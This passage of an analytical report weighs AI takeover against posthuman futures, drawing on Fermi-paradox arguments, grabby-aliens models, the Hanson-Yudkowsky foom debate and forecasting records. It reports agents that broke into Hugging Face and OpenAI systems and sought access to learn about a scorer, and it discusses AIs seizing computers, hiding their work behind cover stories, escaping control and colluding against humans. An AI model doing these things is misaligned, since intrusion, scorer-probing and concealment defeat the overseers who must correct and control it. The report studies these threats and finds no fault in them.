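Nobody has tested whether AI systems could defeat human resistance either. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on the 19th. The delay shows poor monitoring more than an ability to overcome people trying to stop an attack. The attack had slowed by the 12th, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems, an episode that Wijk and colleagues did not investigate.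 Even so, the agents depended on computers that people owned and could switch off.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers. Researchers can't safely test this prediction about future systems by letting one try. Uuk and colleagues expect the same difficulty with all the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger grows.

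There is even less evidence of any wish to expand. In SysAdmin, models gathered more resources than the job required in fewer than 1% of tasks, and the July agents sought access mainly to learn about a scorer. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* includes a more direct test, which offers a model choices with no task attached and counts how often the model picks the one that gives it more power. Even if a model always picked that option, the test would show only a preference among written options. Inferring from this preference that an AI would dismantle planets still depends on the theory of instrumental convergence.

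## What does the absence of visible alien civilisations tell us?

The absence of visible alien civilisations is evidence about whether machines would spread through space, which tests of present AI systems can't show. If spreading is feasible and capable minds tend to do it, some civilisation older than ours should have done it already. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this problem at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked his colleagues, "Where are they?"

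### Hart's Fact A and Tipler's machines

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from the observation that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He concluded that there are probably no other civilisations in our galaxy. To reach this conclusion, he had to rule out four other explanations for Fact A.

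Neither the difficulty of interstellar travel nor a lack of time seems to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Hart calculated that a fusion rocket could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and stop again, with about nine times its own weight in fuel. If settlers went to the hundred nearest stars and each colony then sent out its own ships, they would cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, or twice that with long pauses between trips. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first starfaring species had appeared within the last two million years.

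Aliens might also prefer to stay at home, devote themselves to contemplation, blow themselves up, or treat the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every species at every stage of its history. If there were 10,000 civilisations, a few might have died in nuclear wars, but hardly all of them. The last alternative, that visitors came and left, fails for a similar reason, because it requires that no other species able to come here wanted to stay.

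Hart mostly pictured living settlers. In 1980 Tipler replaced them with self-replicating probes. As the biologist Leonard Ornstein pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), probes avoid both the fragility of living travellers and the cost of keeping them alive. With probes, a single launch by one civilisation could be enough to fill the galaxy. Rees remarked that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and Tipler replied in his 2007 paper that "they aren't here", which he considered an undeniable fact.

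That is true of settlers, but nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule out a small, inactive probe on an asteroid. Searches farther away have limits too. A civilisation that captures starlight must release the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. A civilisation using 5% could have escaped notice. Radio leakage like ours would be detectable only within about 60 light years.

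### Would cautious civilisations refuse to build probes?

Carl Sagan and William Newman warned of runaway copying in a 1983 reply to Tipler. According to Wiley, who disagrees with them, they argued that no wise civilisation would risk building self-replicating probes, since a mutated probe might even destroy its makers.

Tipler had already conceded the danger and suggested building in checks that would stop any faulty copy from working. Wiley compares the risk with human cancer and adds that an advanced probe should be at least as intelligent as a person, and so able to recognise a dangerous offspring. He proposes that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans spreading like a cancer, we shouldn't expect it of probes either. This test works only if the probes are wise as well as brilliant, which people who fear an AI takeover doubt.

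Even if Sagan and Newman were right about the danger, the danger alone would not explain the silence. A single reckless civilisation could still build the probes, and a runaway swarm would be much easier to notice than a controlled one.

Others have suggested that expansion starts and then stalls. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, each new colony either keeps colonising or stops for good. If only a third keep going and each has about five neighbours within range, inactive colonies end up surrounding the active ones. Wiley reran the model but let colonies die or switch between colonising and not colonising. Gaps then opened between the inactive colonies, and the expansion could eventually reach every star. Others have proposed that mutant probes would prey on the rest. Wiley answers that a predator can't catch probes that are already travelling away from it at full speed, so it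 could at most protect the region behind it.

Wiley also estimated how many probes should be in the Solar System now:

probes = societies × share that launch probes × launches each × share of the galaxy reached

His low guesses (100,000 societies, 10%, one launch, 1%) give 100 probes, and his high ones give 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the number of societies, which includes colonies as well as home planets. Nobody has measured that number, and the result is zero if no other civilisation ever arose.

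Neither Sagan nor Tipler won this debate, according to *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022). Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, that our place in the universe is unlikely to be special, and Tipler relied on Occam's razor, that the simplest explanation is best.

### Other galaxies make the puzzle larger

Hart and Tipler considered only our own galaxy. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that probes could travel between galaxies, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now.

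A civilisation that set out a billion years ago at half the speed of light could have travelled 500 million light years by now, ignoring the expansion of space. A sphere of that radius around us contains roughly 200,000 bright galaxies. Suppose that, on average, one galaxy in a thousand had produced such a civilisation in time. Our own galaxy would probably have produced none, so if civilisations could not cross between galaxies, their absence here would need no explanation. If they could, we would expect about 200 to have been near enough to reach us, and the chance of there being none would be e^(−200), or about 1 in 10^87.

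So if travel between galaxies is practical, civilisations that spread must be far rarer than one per thousand galaxies.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Whether the silence is surprising depends on how many civilisations one expected. The usual estimate comes from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets on which life begins, the share of those that produce intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

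Sandberg and colleagues object to using a single best guess for each factor. Suppose, for example, there is a 50% chance that life begins easily and the galaxy has about 200 civilisations, and a 50% chance that life almost never begins and the galaxy has practically none. Someone who uses the average of 100 will calculate the chance of an empty galaxy as e^(−100), about 4 in 10^44, and find the silence astonishing, even though the real chance is about one half.

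"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the middle values gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. But when a computer repeatedly draws the factors at random, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because a few small factors can make the product tiny.

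The real uncertainty is much wider, because nobody knows how often chemistry turns into life or how much of a young planet has suitable conditions for it. Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous. The average for N is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32, because a few possibilities with very high N account for nearly all of the average.

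They next asked how much various observations should change these estimates.

| Observation taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 randomly chosen stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in the infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
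| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Astronomers have searched so few stars that their failure to find radio signals barely matters. The last row is more dramatic, but it depends on the assumption that civilisations go on to settle the galaxy.

The silence could mean that life rarely begins or that civilisations soon end. Sandberg and colleagues find that it mostly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. In the last row of the table, the median share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation hardly changes. They conclude that the silence is little reason to expect our own extinction.

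The 50 orders of magnitude are a judgement, and critics might prefer a smaller figure. As a check, Sandberg and colleagues combined other scientists' published guesses and still got a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Their conclusion about extinction is also fairly robust. It would fail if scientists could narrow the uncertainty about how life and intelligence arise to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of becoming detectable proved radically uncertain too.

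### Fast-expanding civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) instead ask what the silence implies if some civilisations do expand. Their model has three inputs and assumes that these "grabby" civilisations spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there.

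Hanson and colleagues' model depends partly on the number of hard steps, meaning evolutionary steps that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. To estimate n, they use the fact that on a planet where all the steps happen in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so the average gap should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. They choose six as a cautious middle value.

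Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, the hard steps imply that nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, which makes our early arrival puzzling. The proposed explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it empty must arrive before then. Our own date is the second input. Hanson and colleagues treat it as typical of when expanding civilisations begin and use it to estimate how often they do.

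The third input is speed. Light from a civilisation that begins a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us, again ignoring the expansion of space. If the civilisation spreads at 10% of light speed, it arrives nine billion years after we could first have seen it. At 50% the gap is a billion years, and at 90% it is only about 110 million. Slow expanders would therefore usually be visible across much of the sky, whereas fast ones usually arrive soon after they become visible. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that expanding civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light.

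These inputs imply that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

The cosmologist S. Jay Olson had built similar models earlier. In these, civilisations start at scattered points and grow like bubbles in boiling water, until they meet. If M is the average number that began early enough and near enough to have reached a given point, the share of space that nobody has reached is

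untouched share = e^(−M)

Hanson and colleagues estimate that 40–50% of the universe's volume is already occupied, which corresponds to an M of about 0.5 to 0.7. Olson also estimated expansion speed from the empty sky and treated our date as typical, but he needed a detailed account of how often civilisations arise at each point in cosmic history. Hanson and colleagues replaced that account with a simpler power law, T^n.

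The argument that these neighbours exist depends heavily on our being early. If planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, then even with six hard steps we would be among roughly the first tenth of civilisations, which is hardly a coincidence that needs explaining. Hanson and colleagues think it unjustified to exclude the planets of small stars, since life might take many routes other than Earth's. But nobody has found life on such a planet, and ours is still the only civilisation we know of.

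In the grabby aliens model, "quiet" civilisations, which stay at home, must outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one ever existed in our galaxy. Hearing from a quiet neighbour would therefore suggest that a civilisation like ours has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever spreading.

### Does AI destroy civilisations before they spread?

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), by the University of Manchester astronomer Michael Garrett, proposes a reason why such civilisations would be rare. Garrett argues that any technical civilisation will develop superintelligence before it has self-sustaining colonies on other planets, because improving software is easier than building them. While everyone still lives on one planet, an AI-directed war or a superintelligence that treats its makers as a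 nuisance could kill them all. He puts the typical lifetime of a technical civilisation at 100 to 200 years.

With optimistic values for the other factors, Drake's equation becomes N ≈ 0.01 L, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. This is consistent with the silence but only weakly supports Garrett's theory. He derives the short lifetime from his account of AI and has not measured it separately. The galaxy would also be just as quiet if life rarely began, however long civilisations lasted.

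A more serious problem is that the machines would still exist after killing their makers. Garrett himself says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. If a superintelligence displaced its makers and then built a Dyson swarm, astronomers would see the same waste heat as if the makers had built it. An AI takeover can explain the silence only if the machines die out, stay put or hide.

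Alien AIs might die out if they killed their makers before they could run mines and chip factories by themselves, or if a nuclear war destroyed both. But a capable AI would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed anyone, as the fictional AI in *AI 2027* does. Such extinctions could explain the absence of visible alien civilisations only if AIs everywhere failed to wait.

Machines might stay put because their goals are modest or short-term, or because they have turned inward, as Smart predicts. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), the astronomer Sergei Popov has proposed that civilisations will hand complex decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. But many writers predict an AI takeover because they expect almost any AI to want more resources. Someone who accepts that reasoning can't easily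 claim that the machines would then ignore the resources of every other star.

Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets quickly. Regulation might help whatever the cause of the silence. Settlement offers less protection against a hostile superintelligence, because a radio signal reaches Mars in at most 22 minutes and the machines could follow.

### Could the machines expand quietly?

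Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, argues that advanced civilisations would expand in a way that is hard to see. He agrees with Popov that AI would have no interest in a galactic empire, but thinks it would still want backups, because a single planet or star can suffer a disaster. Machines could keep archives, genomes and frozen embryos safe around other stars.

Such backups would take little energy to launch. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed carries about 4.5×10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth's orbit would receive in about nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to every star within about 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, they could spread across the galaxy in roughly 10 million years while producing almost no waste heat.

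Ivliev compares the cost of the programme with the chance of a disaster multiplied by the value of what it would destroy, and concludes that a rational civilisation would send backups. He leaves out the chance that the backups would fail and the danger that a distant colony could become a rival. He proposes limits on replication and regular checks, but it is hard to see who would enforce them over thousands of light years.

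Hart's objection also applies to quiet expansion, which would go unseen only if every colony remained quiet for millions of years. A colony that decided to use all its star's energy, and taught its descendants to do the same, would eventually become visible. An AI that took control to acquire resources seems especially unlikely to settle for a few small archives.

Ivliev thinks that probes would be so cheap and useful that at least one old civilisation would have sent some here. Since we have found none, he concludes that civilisations able to run an industry in space without biological help probably never arose within reach of us. The barrier could be the origin of life, self-destruction through AI, or anything else before that stage.

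The proposal is at least partly testable. Spacecraft have photographed the Moon in detail, and researchers could search the images for artefacts. Asteroids and stable orbits are also promising places to look because a probe could last there for a very long time. Future telescopes could look for unexplained lights on the night side of nearby planets, or atmospheres that seem engineered. Finding an old probe would support Ivliev's account of how civilisations expand but refute his claim that none arose within reach. Finding nothing would support that claim only if the search was sensitive enough to detect small, inactive machines, and no search so far has been.

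Quiet expansion would also undermine Hanson and colleagues' estimate of expansion speed, which assumes we would notice an occupied region. They suggest that if expansion changes a region only subtly, astronomers could look for faint circular borders on the sky where occupied regions meet untouched ones.

### What the silence implies for Earth

Hanson's 1990s essay *The Great Filter* uses that name for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. We may have been lucky enough to pass the main obstacle already, but if it is still ahead, we will probably fail too. Hanson warned that discovering aliens, even fossils, would probably be bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the more likely it is that the main obstacle is still ahead.

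A short calculation shows how this fits with Sandberg and colleagues' more relaxed conclusion. Let r be the chance, judged before looking at the sky, that civilisations are too rare for us to see any, and q the chance that civilisations never spread, for whatever reason. Assume for simplicity that r and q are independent and that we would certainly see expanding civilisations if they were common. Then the silence changes q to

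q / (q + (1 − q) r)

The table starts with a 10% chance that civilisations never spread.

| Chance that civilisations are rare (r) | Chance that they never spread, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 38% to 52% before considering the silence. On their figures, the silence raises the 10% only to about 20%. If astronomers found that life had begun independently on Mars, r would fall and our prospects would look worse. But finding simple microbes would not show that intelligence is common, because the step from microbes to intelligence might still be extremely rare.

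The silence is also weaker evidence of an empty universe if expanding civilisations prevent others from arising. Observers who evolve in an untouched region see empty surroundings, even if civilisations are spreading rapidly elsewhere. An empty sky therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the universe will still be unclaimed when our descendants get there.

The sky would look the same whether civilisations died out, found travel between stars impossible, or chose to stay at home, so a low chance of spreading does not imply a high chance of extinction.

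The absence of visible alien civilisations is almost no evidence about whether humans or AI will be in control, because humans and the machines that replaced them would be equally visible if they spread. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that no minds from Earth will ever spread, a 45% chance that humans will lead the expansion, and a 45% chance that an AI will do so after taking control. If seeing no alien civilisations leads them to raise the first figure to 18%, the other two each fall to 41%.

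## Where do posthuman and takeover accounts disagree?

Astronomical observations provide almost no evidence about who would lead an expansion from Earth, so writers argue from premises about minds, competition and speed. Writers on posthuman futures disagree about these premises almost as much with one another as with people who fear an AI takeover.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from an argument the two had on a blog in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Both expected machines to overtake ordinary humans. Hanson expected uploads to come first and to compete with one another, while Yudkowsky expected one AI, designed from scratch, to take over the world.

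### Joining the machines or facing them

If people merge with machines, as Kurzweil predicts, they could still lose control to the artificial part of their own minds rather than to a separate AI. If that part becomes a billion times as capable as the biological part, the person stays in charge only if the artificial part has the right aims.

Uploading raises a different difficulty, because an uploaded human and an ordinary one are separate people with separate interests. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what would happen if companies could make uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), before anyone built an AI as capable as a person. A company that needs engineers can copy its best one a million times, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Employers want only the most productive minds, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people.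 A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so.

Ordinary humans couldn't compete with ems (emulated human minds) for work, so they would live on what they owned. After two years of monthly doubling, the economy would be 17 million times its original size. Humans who held a ten-thousandth of it would have more than a thousand times present world output. Anyone who owned nothing when the ems arrived would depend on charity.

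The new rulers in Hanson's scenario are emulated human minds, or ems, and they take power without attacking anyone, but nearly everyone now alive would lose influence. For those people, the result resembles gradual disempowerment more than Kurzweil's merger. Hanson's order of events now looks doubtful because nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI built from scratch has advanced much faster. Ems may arrive too late to found the society he describes.

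### Do values improve, drift or freeze?

Some astronomers have argued that advanced civilisations will be gentle because the others don't last. Sagan and Newman thought that aggressive species would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could settle the galaxy. Michael Papagiannis expected the survivors to have given up material growth, leaving a galaxy full of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

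This argument is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since intelligence could be combined with any goal even if only peaceful species survived. But the argument rules out only species whose members fight one another. A single AI that had already eliminated its rivals would have nobody left to fight, so it could survive without being peaceful.

Hanson expects values to drift because people inherit them along with tools and habits, and competition keeps changing all three. He gives the example of an em (a brain emulation) that is only mildly upset at the prospect of death, because other recent copies of it will live on. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about such a future if almost nobody in it cared about what people value now. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as he expected it to be, not as he wanted it to be. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't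 help someone decide whether to resist the change.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to keep its goals forever once it can guarantee that further changes to itself will leave them intact, though a badly designed one might alter them by accident earlier, while it is still improving itself clumsily. He therefore wanted the first such AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Hanson replied that many people would still see one project's attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war. If the attempt succeeded, it would not meet this report's definition of a takeover, because the AI would serve what humans want. But nobody could overrule the AI if its makers had misjudged what that was.

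### How fast, and for how many?

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better ones until it can dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart's team, which came close to trying this in real life. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

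Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains as they were, whereas an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. Yudkowsky argued that this kind of loop would either fizzle out or explode. Steady exponential growth would need an exactly right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought very unlikely. A simple equation shows how exact it would have to be:

dy/dt = k y^p

Here y is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. Growth is exponential if p is 1, faster than exponential if p is higher, and slower if p is lower. But p can differ from 1 by a fair margin without much effect. By the time the AI is a thousand times as capable, the growth rate has only halved if p is 0.9 and only doubled if p is 1.1. Steady growth is therefore less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky suggested. If p were 2, the rate would be a thousand times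 higher and Yudkowsky would be right. Neither man had a measurement of p.

They also disagreed about how much the AI's capability would have to grow. Hanson reasoned that an AI able to defeat the world's roughly 10^10 people must be about 10^10 times as capable as one person, and that it would start out far less capable than one person. He estimated that its capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude. To grow that much in a week, it would have to double every two and a half hours.

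Yudkowsky rejected this figure. He expected some years of development before the AI reached a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold gain before it could build molecular machinery. He added that a two-year rise would support his argument as well as a one-week rise. A gain of that size over two years means doubling every 5 to 16 weeks, which is no faster than the economy in *The Age of Em*. Capability and economic output are different measures, but the comparison suggests the deeper disagreement was over whether the growth could stay within one machine.

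Hanson thought a single AI couldn't overtake the rest of the world, because ideas leak to competitors. The ancestor of present life left no trace of any rival, but farming and industry spread to many groups, who copied one another and traded. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson said it would still need factories, which are hard to build unnoticed, and that if its rise took two years, the world might spend the second year destroying it. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could invent cover stories, and that people have kept projects secret for two years before.

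Having many AIs would not necessarily protect humans. Yudkowsky feared that AIs able to inspect one another's programs would cooperate easily and cut humans out of their legal system. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs reach such a bargain. Hanson expected the machines to respect some property rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of either would then support people who no longer produced anything. His argument assumes that the machines cannot write a rule that protects one another's property but not ours.

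Whether a change is sudden or slow also depends on whose time is counted. Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by human clocks. In that time, the ems would live through a thousand years or more of their own history, and a human parliament might not yet have passed its first law about them.

### Three reasons to expand

Writers give three different explanations of why minds would leave Earth, and each fails under different conditions.

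| Driver | Who relies on it | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose that people choose | Tsiolkovsky, Bernal, Kurzweil, Olson | Nobody ever wants it enough to launch |
| Selection in favour of those who expand | Hanson | Colonists who never vary, or a government that can police them all |
| A machine's demand for resources | Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Modest or impatient goals, or a limit that the machine obeys |

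In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson expects a small cult to lead the expansion beyond Earth. Nobody who sends a probe to the nearest large galaxy should expect a picture back for at least 5 million years, so no investor will profit from it. Olson therefore looks for a reward that people receive while they are still alive. He finds it in meaning, which would come from a story about the universe that gives its believers a special part and a moral duty. He calls this a religion, even if it is a secular one. Because the believers couldn't recall the probes, they would have to settle their aims before launch, which would give them reason to expel doubters and keep their plans secret.

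A single violation would defeat a ban on launching probes, even if people had kept the ban for a thousand years. Olson concludes that even opponents of expansion would need to send their own probes to occupy other worlds and keep everyone else out.

The prediction of a cult is speculative. A government or a rich company might also want a place in history, and could work openly. But his account explains why distance and delay need not discourage people, since the reward comes from taking part.

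Olson doubts that a machine's demand for resources would cause the expansion, because he thinks an instruction to stay within a small region of space should be much easier to write than one to make everyone happy. But a clear instruction doesn't answer Yudkowsky's doubt about whether training gives an AI the intended goals. Olson's reasoning about bans also weakens his argument, since confinement would have to work for every powerful AI that anyone ever built.

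### How selection works at the frontier

Selection needs neither a purpose nor a hungry machine. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson had already suggested that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or don't multiply end up outnumbered. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turned this idea into a model. Each colony gathers resources at a star and then launches "seeds" towards others, and whoever arrives at a star first keeps it. The number of new colonies that each colony produces is

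G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. Suppose that G is above 1 at the front of the expansion. Some colonists could then leave earlier, with fewer seeds, and still have at least one surviving successor. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1. By then the leading colonists spend everything they have on speed, and on average only one of each colony's seeds survives.

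Tough seeds also become extremely valuable. If a trillion ordinary seeds must be launched for one to arrive, only a million are needed with twice the range, and only a thousand if the range doubles again. Colonists who spent their resources on art or comfort instead would fall behind. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson suggested that such a wave might already have passed through our part of space without staying long.

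Under the same model, colonists have a reason to delay the first departure. If an em economy could keep doubling every month, resources left at home would multiply about 10^15 times while a ship travelled to Proxima Centauri at the speed of light. Hanson infers that colonists shaped by selection would not leave the Solar System until growth at home had slowed, but they might spread within it quickly. If the ems' power use also doubled every month, within about 13 months it would equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth.

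### Before departure or on the way?

Yudkowsky thinks the first AI to improve itself decisively will determine the future before anything leaves Earth. Hanson's 1998 model implies that the frontier will eventually belong to those who expand fastest, whatever the founders wanted. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argues that our descendants can restrain this race to expand if they coordinate strongly enough during a crucial era.

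Selection also needs many generations. Crossing the galaxy from Earth would take about a thousand generations of probes with Barlow's short trips, compared with two or three in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. *Space races* makes this contrast with Hanson's model, in which short journeys give selection many chances to act.

The number of generations would hardly matter if every copy kept the same goals, because selection can only act on differences between colonists. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to guarantee that its goals stay the same through a billion changes to itself. A human government with the same technique could ensure that its probes kept its aims. When the future is settled therefore depends largely on whether anyone can make such a guarantee, which is a problem in computer science more than in astronomy.

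Even a launch might not end the competition. Olson compares a probe that travels at 50% of the speed of light with a rival's at 51%. The faster probe takes about 100,000 fewer years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so it arrives first even if it leaves thousands of years later. Whoever launches first therefore has a motive to stop everyone else on Earth from ever launching, and Olson fears that a committed group might use violence to do it.

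### One sequence, four readings

Each account can describe machines automating research, building self-replicating industry, surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm and sending out probes. Some of the later entries extend an author's reasoning to steps the author did not discuss.

| Step | Kurzweil | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Enhanced people think with their machines | Many companies hire fast ems | One AI improves itself and escapes control | Companies replace researchers to save money |
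| Self-replicating industry | Merged minds own it | Rival firms own most of it, and humans live on investments | The AI no longer needs people | Humans lose their value as workers and taxpayers |
| Dyson swarm | It powers larger minds | Rivals divide the sunlight | The AI takes what its goal requires | Machines outbid people for energy |
| Probes | Intelligence spreads through the universe | The fastest colonists win | Copies carry the AI's fixed goal | Competition continues elsewhere |

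Yudkowsky's account differs from the others at the stage of automated research, when he expects humans to lose the ability to correct the AI. Kurzweil and Kulveit's group could agree about that stage but disagree about industry, where Kurzweil expects people to remain part of the minds in charge and Kulveit's group expects them to become unnecessary. The predictions of Hanson's selection model differ from the others only once the probes leave.

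For people on Earth, the swarm could be the most dangerous step. Amadori and colleagues cite a warning that an AI in need of energy might capture all the Sun's light and leave none for the Earth. Sparing the Earth would mean giving up almost none of that light, so the danger depends on the goals of the swarm's owner, and therefore on events two steps earlier. By the time anyone could see the swarm being built, it would be too late to influence those goals.

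### Two attempts to classify the disagreements

Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by AI researchers, executives and policy writers and sorted them into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first state or company to build superintelligence keeps control of it and overpowers everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control of the superintelligence. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and the economy recognisable.

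The scheme separates questions about AI's power from questions about control, but it works less well for classifying people. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge, and they quote Dario Amodei under all three doctrines. They chose the quotations as illustrations and did not count how many experts hold each view. They give contact addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, and at Conjecture, an AI company. The doctrines also have no obvious place for *The Age of Em*, in which an economy survives but humans are no longer at its centre, or for Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI.

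*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a more systematic method. Two language models extracted each guest's reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme popular with technologists. A third model combined the results and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% were contradictory. The models searched these for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests resolved all their others.

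| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree, mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will block bad ones, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

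The 9,182 pairs are less evidence than they seem, because they reuse only 193 conclusions, all from guests on one podcast. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked the extraction, not the later comparisons. Speakers also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

Koçak and colleagues found a different pattern when guests discussed AI companions. Values and definitions seemed to matter more, because people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure. The dispute between posthuman and takeover writers may fall between the two patterns. Evidence could show whether one AI is likely to get far ahead of all the others, but it couldn't settle whether an em is the person it was copied from, or whether Moravec's machines should be seen as our children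 or our conquerors.

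## How do writers forecast these futures, and how accurate have they been?

Many of the disagreements between these writers are about forecasts, so it matters how accurate similar forecasts have been. Exploratory engineering gives limits but no dates, the lack of any sign of alien civilizations gives no dates either, and Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises, runs to 2070, so none of these methods has much of a track record yet. Trend extrapolation, curves fitted to economic history, expert surveys and scenarios do give dates, and many of those dates have passed.

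### Kurzweil's marks and Vinge's deadline

Kurzweil uses his law of accelerating returns to estimate how much computing power will be available in a given year, then predicts what people will be able to do with it. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the predictions for 2009 himself and counted 127 of 147 as correct or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another of his counts, 89 "entirely correct" out of 108, and finds his predictions hard to score.

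Stuart Armstrong, co-author of "Eternity in Six Hours", organised independent gradings of both lists. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that, for the first list, nine volunteers each received 172 statements from the book in random order and judged as many as they could.

| Predictions | Grader | Judged correct, at least weakly |
|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| For 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% |
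| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% |

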